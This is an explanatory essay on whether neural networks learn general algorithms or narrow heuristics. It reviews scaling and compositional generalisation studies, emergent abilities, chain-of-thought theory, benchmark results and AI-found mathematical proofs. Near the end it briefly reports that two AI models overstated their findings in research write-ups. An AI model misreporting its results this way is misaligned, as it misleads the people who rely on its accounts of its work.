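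It is not surprising that the share stayed above half. How often a word follows four others is a fair estimate of how likely it is to come next, so any good predictor of text will match these statistics much of the time, whatever its method. If a model has learned general procedures, they should matter most for the minority of words that these statistics predict badly. The study is good evidence that models of all sizes pass through a phase of simple heuristics, as Chan and colleagues also found, but weak evidence that large models never leave that phase.

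### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalisation, which means answering correctly on new combinations of familiar parts, is a harder test of whether scale leads networks to learn rules. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of parts that eventually no training set can contain them all. Choosing 3 parts out of 16 gives 560 combinations, and choosing 6 out of 32 gives about 906,000.

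Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built tasks out of M modules, each of which is a grid of random weights Θ. A task chooses up to K of them, gives each a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up to make a small network:

output = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … ) x)

Here x is the input and Ω is a grid of weights that all the tasks share. The researchers trained an ordinary feed-forward network to produce the same output from x and a description of the task, then tested it on tasks it had not trained on.

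The networks did better on the withheld tasks when there were more modules, or when each task combined more of them. The number of training tasks needed to reach an R² of 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did consistently better, given enough data. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed accuracy, a network can handle every combination of modules with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every task would require exponentially more neurons. The theorem shows that a comparatively small general solution exists, but not that training will find it.

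Every module had to appear in at least one training task, and the modules could not split into groups that never appeared together. If modules 1 to 8 only appear with each other, and so do modules 9 to 16, then different sets of modules can produce identical training data but different outputs on a task that mixes the two groups. No learner could tell from the data which set is correct. The networks failed when the training tasks broke either condition. They also did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

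When the networks succeeded, a linear probe could identify from their activations which modules a task used, even when the task was described only by example inputs and outputs. The probe could not identify the modules from those examples directly (its R² was −0.23, worse than always predicting the average), but it reached 0.90 on the activations of the third layer. Some networks were given the list of modules and still failed on new combinations, and the probe no longer recovered the list well from their deeper layers. In four image generators, the same kind of probe worked better on the kinds of scene that the generators drew more successfully. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know how the networks use this information.

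Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reach a less optimistic conclusion in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. They trained image networks to report two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and withheld some pairings of the two. Accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on the withheld pairings when the networks were trained on four times as many pictures of the other pairings, but adding new pairings to the training data helped far more.

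The experiment on quantity was an extreme case, because each of three values of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If every red object in training is a square and every blue one a circle, a network can use colour as a shortcut, and more such pictures won't prevent this. The theory of Redhardt and colleagues would predict the failure, because such data also breaks the condition that groups of parts must not stay separate. But the networks also struggled when each value appeared with two of the three values of the other property, which connects all the values. In one dataset, accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on new pairings.

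Uselis and colleagues found that results depended on the share of possible pairings in the training data. Below about 10%, the networks did no better than chance on new pairings. Above about 75%, they were more than 90% accurate on most datasets, and their representations had become nearly additive, with one component for each property. Additive representations make new combinations easy, since

red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square

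The researchers proved that if a model's representations are perfectly additive and their components are sufficiently independent, two pairings per value are enough for the model to get all the others right. Large pretrained image models such as CLIP had this structure only partly. They did better than networks trained from scratch, but still improved when the classifier trained on top of them saw more pairings. Even in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, most of the adjective-noun pairings the researchers checked never occur.

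The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, because Redhardt and colleagues scaled their data by adding new tasks, which is what Uselis and colleagues call diversity. They differ on how much diversity is enough. In some families, Redhardt and colleagues held back 99% or more of the tasks, and performance still improved as those families grew. One likely reason for the difference is that their families were much larger, so even a small share of the tasks included each module in many combinations. Their networks also received an explicit description of each task, while the image networks had to separate colour from shape themselves.

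Making a model larger may help less than training it on new combinations. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) measured how much data GPT-2 networks needed to get all the combinations in a task right. With n symbols, the amount grew roughly as n to a power between 2 and 2.5, so twice as many symbols required four to six times as much data. The power was the same for networks of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. *AlgBench* (2026) found that extra parameters help reasoning models much more with some kinds of algorithm than with others.

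### Larger networks with the same gaps

Larger networks can extend a task further and still have gaps that random tests miss. An early example is the Neural GPU, a network from 2015 that applies the same layers once for every symbol of its input. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained many copies on arithmetic with numbers of about 20 digits and tested them on much longer ones. These are the shares of copies with less than 1% error, over 13 tasks:

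| Filters per layer | On the training data | On longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 70% | 41% |
| 128 | 99% | 53% |
| 256 | 100% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that larger models generalise better, and the largest ones learned decimal multiplication in conditions where smaller ones failed. But the table suggests that size mostly helped the networks fit the training data. At every model size, a little over half of the networks that fit the training data also handled longer inputs.

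The successful copies added more than 99% of random 100-digit numbers correctly, but most of the decimal ones failed when a carry had to travel further than about six digits, which almost never happens with random numbers. Adding long carries to the training data extended this limit only to about the length of the training numbers. The networks applied their layers once per digit, which is enough steps to pass a carry along the whole number, so a lack of steps doesn't explain the failure. A network that could multiply random 100-digit numbers got 2 × 2 right but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One such network got 38 of the 100 products of two single digits wrong when the digits were padded this way.

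Price and colleagues also trained the same adder 1,121 times from different random starting points. In 94% of the runs, the network began to fail at carries of seven to nine digits. Nearly all the others handled carries of at least 33 digits, and the best handled 112. Whether a network learned something close to the real rule was therefore largely a matter of chance. Extrapolating from the best runs, they estimated that finding a network able to carry across 1,000 digits would take about 200 million attempts.

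### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Chance also matters in the dispute over whether large language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, such as reasoning in several steps, are absent in small models and appear abruptly above a certain size. They called these abilities emergent. If they are right, a large model may have learned a procedure that a small one shows no sign of. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a "mirage" caused by how researchers score the answers.

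Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit sum and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. Raising that probability from 80% to 90% and then to 99% raises the share of fully correct sums from 11% to 35% and then to 90%. A test that counts only fully correct sums therefore makes steady improvement look sudden. A pass mark has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a score that grows with the logarithm of model size. If the test reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at one model size, although nothing in the model has changed abruptly.

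Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two sets of multiple-choice questions by the probability they assigned to the right answer, instead of by the number of right answers. Performance still stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks that found no sharp transition on any of them.

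Both findings could be right if individual models change abruptly at different sizes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with hundreds of random starting points for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. A researcher who trained one network per size would see a smooth curve or a sudden jump depending on the random starting points.

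The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the count of right answers with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created them. Size still mattered, since single-layer networks of every width tested were perfect on familiar lengths but never handled the longer sums. But the smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most did. This is a reason for caution about the OLMo-2 comparison of countries, which involved only one model of each size. With another run at each size, the 7-billion-parameter model might have learned the task, or the 13-billion-parameter model might have failed to.

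A jump in performance does not have to involve an algorithm. Zhao and colleagues partly retrained a small language model 80 times on multiple-choice questions. The runs again formed two clusters, but those in the lower-scoring cluster had failed to learn to answer with a valid letter.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it suddenly gains an ability. The study used ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Each run either learned this abruptly or never learned it, and the time of learning varied with the random starting point. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded.

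At the time of the jump, some heads began to attend to the previous token, and others to the place where the same sequence had occurred before. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the new ability. The rest of the network could evidently already do most of the task once it had the right attention patterns.

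They saw the same process more clearly in a small transformer that had to output 16 bits, each the parity of a different set of three input bits. The total loss fell in steps, and at each step the network learned which three bits determined one of the outputs. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right bits from the start, the network learned the whole task almost immediately. A large language model may learn thousands of such subtasks at different times, in which case its overall loss would fall smoothly even if it learned each one suddenly.

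## Reasoning written out in steps, and problems no one had solved

Most of the networks described so far had to answer at once. A language model can instead write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Since 2024, companies have trained "reasoning models" to write very long chains of thought. This changes what we can infer from a right answer, because a model may use thousands of tokens to complete a procedure that it could not complete in a single pass through the network.

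### Bounded work for each token

A transformer does the same amount of serial work for every token because it has a fixed number of layers. Suppose someone shuffles five different cups by swapping two at a time, and a model has to give the final order. A longer list of swaps takes more steps to follow, but the number of layers stays the same. If the model writes down the new order after every swap, each step depends only on the previous order and the next swap. There are 120 orders and ten possible swaps, so a lookup table with 1,200 entries is enough to follow a list of any length.

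Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the theorems that make this precise. The usual yardstick is TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, and their number may grow only polynomially with n, the length of the input. For transformers whose internal numbers have about log n bits, the results are:

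| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About n | Every finite automaton, but nothing that takes more than about n² steps |
| Polynomially many in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

The middle two rows come largely from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). Its constructions use an idealised attention that averages exactly over the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, and a slightly more flexible version of the usual normalisation. The gaps between the rows also depend on unproved beliefs. Most theorists expect TC⁰ to be smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. The claim about the cup problem depends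 on a stronger belief, that TC⁰ is smaller even than NC¹, an intermediate class whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so if this belief is right, no transformer that answers at once can solve it for lists of every length.

To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. The hard part is working out which symbol the machine reads next, because the tape is recorded only as this history of steps. Suppose the machine wrote *a* and moved right, wrote *b* and moved right, then wrote *c* and moved left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is now one cell to the right of where it started. It last wrote *b* in that cell, so it now reads *b*.

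Attention computes averages more easily than sums, so position 3 appears as 0.3 after ten steps and as 0.15 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each average with one divided by the number of steps, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These pairs point in the same direction, so scaling them to the same length makes them identical, and attention can then match the two visits to the same cell.

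*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result even for networks whose weights can take only three values, provided that the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the machine's running time.

Like the earlier theorems about depth, these results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They do mean that we should look for an algorithm in the text as well as in the weights. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape, so one transformer with fixed weights could in principle follow any procedure described in its text.

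### An algorithm in the text

In the cup example, the weights hold only a lookup table, but the whole system gets every list right by repeating one simple step, so it runs an algorithm by the definition used so far. The narrow arithmetic rules that researchers found in Llama3-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku could serve as the lookup table in a similar system. If a model writes down every digit and carry, rules for single digits are enough to add numbers of any length, and writing each result as a discrete symbol rounds off small errors. So the heuristics view could be right about the weights, and someone relying on it could still wrongly predict the model's answers.

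However, the written steps don't necessarily show the algorithm the model used. After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, but it had used a different method. It gave that description after the answer, whereas steps written before an answer can influence it. To find out whether they did, a researcher has to intervene, for example by altering a written step and checking whether the answer changes.

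### Multiplication in "Faith and Fate"

Dziri, Lu and colleagues made an influential case against such reasoning in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on multiplication, it did well on problems of the sizes in its training examples but failed on larger ones, even when the examples included the written steps. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen. Merrill and Sabharwal recount that GPT-4 also did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps.

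Multiplication lies within TC⁰, so the ceiling in the table can't explain the failure. A wide enough transformer could multiply long numbers in one pass, and training is a likelier obstacle. In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber found evidence for this by training a small GPT-2 network with written steps and then gradually removing them. The network learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers in one pass with up to 99% accuracy, while ordinary training failed beyond four digits.

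Dziri and colleagues also argued more generally that errors build up. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, assuming nothing corrects its mistakes. If the model does every step three times, with independent errors, and keeps the majority result, its success rate over 1,000 steps rises to about 99.7%.

*Faith and Fate* is still good evidence about the models of 2023, but it doesn't establish a limit for transformers. Bie and colleagues found that models working without code still lost accuracy on long sums in 2025. Models that can run code can now easily avoid the problem by using an ordinary program to do the multiplication.

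### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten disks. Giving them the algorithm did not help much. Close to the point of failure, the models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

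Lawsen and other critics objected that a stack of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, that is about 330,000 tokens, several times more than the models could write. They also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three cannot be solved under the rules, yet failing to solve them counted as an error.

The second objection is decisive for those puzzles. The first explains less than it seems to, because solving the puzzle with ten disks takes only 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which is well within the limit, so the models did fail to carry out a simple procedure that they could state.

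Meyerson and colleagues largely removed this difficulty later in 2025. They asked a language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The system solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The researchers had supplied the strategy, so the result shows only that the system could follow a strategy reliably, not that it could find one. It also fits the theory, since voting made each step dependable and the text recorded where the disks were.

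### The "mirage" of the training distribution

Zhao, Tan and colleagues argued in August 2025 that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage that vanishes outside the training distribution. They trained small transformers from scratch on puzzles that involved shifting or rotating the letters of short strings. When tested on new combinations of these operations, different lengths or a different format, the networks often wrote plausible steps that led to wrong answers.

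The experiment shows what very narrow training does. Redhardt and colleagues' networks likewise needed varied training tasks before they could handle new combinations. A large language model trains on far more varied text, so we can't assume it will fail where the small networks did. The warning is still useful because outsiders rarely know what a leading model trained on, so they can't tell how unfamiliar a new test is.

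### Knowing an algorithm and carrying it out

*AlgBench*, from January 2026, has over 3,000 original problems, each of which requires one of 27 named algorithms. The prompt tells the model which one to use. These are the average scores of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, one of the strongest models tested:

| Kind of algorithm | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | brute-force search | 92% |
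| Ordered data | binary search | 88% |
| Networks of connected points | network flow | 70% |
| Best choice at each step | greedy methods | 69% |
| Best solution overall | dynamic programming | 49% |
| Search guided by estimates | A* | 49% |

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller versions of it. Even among dynamic programming problems, the model's accuracy varied from 65% on one type to 18% on another. Someone who had learned dynamic programming as a single general method would presumably not show such a gap, unless the second type required much longer calculations.

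Increasing model size helped more with some kinds of algorithm than others. The Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored more than twice as high as the one with 4 billion on greedy methods and similar algorithms, and over 80% higher on algorithms for networks of connected points. Scores on brute-force search rose by less than 20%, because the small model was already good at it. Scores on dynamic programming and guided search also rose only marginally, even though the small model had ample room to improve on them.

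The wrong answers suggest that execution was often the problem. Models would set up a correct table and begin to fill it in, then write something like "Wait, maybe there is a better solution" and start again with another method. *AlgBench* attributes this to reinforcement learning that rewards varied text and so discourages the long runs of predictable numbers and brackets that such tables need. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a model differently. They also capped every answer at 32,000 tokens, which makes the test hardest for the algorithms with the longest written calculations. The results show that models of 2025 had patchy ability, but not whether a model that fails has a poor grasp of the algorithm or just stops carrying it out too soon.

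### The Navier–Stokes proofs

All these tests used problems whose solutions people already knew. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous problems that nobody had solved.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that blowup can occur in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. The proof was found in 88 hours by about 10,000 agents, copies of an unreleased model that could run code and read a stored version of the internet. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can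 check every step.

OpenAI's staff directed some of this work. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some of which required proving the opposite of others. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used a model to collect the best ideas from each group and shared them with the other groups.

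The general strategy came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, explains it in terms of an abstract equation N(u) = f, where u is the motion of the fluid and f is the outside force. Suppose we already have a solution u₁ with force f₁. We add a correction u₂ that varies over much shorter distances, at the cost of a small extra force f₂:

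N(u₁ + u₂) = f₁ + f₂

If u₂ is fairly large while f₂ is tiny, we can repeat the step at ever finer scales, and the motion may then blow up while the total force stays smooth. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained blowup this way, but their total force was rough, so their results did not solve the prize problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI and a second group both relied heavily on this strategy, and the AI systems worked out how to make the force smooth.

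The second group was the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who worked with several companies' models. In November they went further with an AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, and a similar proof for the Euler equations, written with Matei Coiculescu. Tao (2026) reports both results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both proofs have Lean versions. The Navier–Stokes proof builds an approximate solution by computer and then shows rigorously that an exact one lies nearby, a route that experts had expected to work.

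Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof exists only as an enormous Lean file. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of several modern theories, but mathematicians still have to extract its strategy. Until they do, we can't say whether it contains a new idea or an unusually long combination of old ones.

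### Fifty unpublished calculations in physics

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research problems with unpublished numerical answers that nobody could guess. Each problem would typically take a leading expert in its field about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem. Without web access, it and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46 right.

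Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because they apply known techniques to a new case. In one, a published paper had analysed a type of five-dimensional black hole, and the agent had to calculate a particular time for a four-dimensional version. An expert would find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care at the end points, where the equations are difficult to handle. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

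The small drop without web access suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, including the formulas they had to adapt. As far as the researchers know, though, none of the answers was public at the time of the test. Some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so a few answers might have leaked into training data.

### Retrieval, recombination and search

Retrieving stored answers cannot explain these results. Leaks could hardly account for nearly all the physics answers, and no one had a proof of Navier–Stokes blowup that a model could have stored. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work, and in any case the pair then had only an unverified proof for an easier version of the equations.

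The recombination of learned techniques is much harder to exclude. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a model's guess at each step is right one time in ten. The model will need about 10²⁰ attempts if it can check only the finished proof, but only about 200 guesses if it can check each step before going on. A system that makes mediocre guesses can therefore solve very hard problems if it can reliably reject mistakes and has a large budget, such as 130 billion tokens.

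In OpenAI's account, though, the Lean check came after the agents had found the proof. During the search they apparently relied on their own judgement of partial arguments and on whatever they could test by running code. That judgement had to be good, since thousands of agents building on one another's errors would not have found a proof. The physics results are even harder to attribute to search, because three dollars doesn't pay for many attempts and the agents had no checker to confirm when they had reached the right number. They must have applied the techniques reliably to cases they had not seen.

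A proof technique that worked only in the contexts where the model learned it would be useless for a new theorem, so the rules involved can't be as narrow as a rule for sums near 92. The results are strong evidence of compositional generalisation, in which the model combines whole techniques. Much human mathematics also consists of combining known techniques. The weights may hold a large collection of these techniques, which the model uses while proposing, checking and revising ideas in the text it writes, or they may hold compact general procedures. The proofs and answers alone are equally compatible with both.

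### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI which suggests that the models lack a general procedure for research. If they had one, we might expect them to do well wherever they can run experiments. The models had to invent a way of training language models as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model learns by teaching itself from its earlier mistakes. Although they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models also overstated their findings in their write-ups.

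*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar weakness in two case studies. In each, agents had six days and a large computing budget to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

Part of the explanation could be that testing each idea for a training method takes a training run, and the results are noisy. If one idea in a hundred is good and there is only enough compute for 30 runs, the chance of trying at least one good idea is only 26%. A system that depends on search and checking should do worse under these conditions than in mathematics, which is what happened. But people invented the method under the same conditions, so they must choose their experiments better or have some other advantage.

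The comparison is also harsh, because the target was a published success and most researchers who try to improve training methods don't match the best recent paper either. It involved only one target method, so the scores of 15% and 2% are weak evidence about research in general. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so the test isn't valid for them.

Both tested models are older than the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and their scores may already be out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluation group METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).
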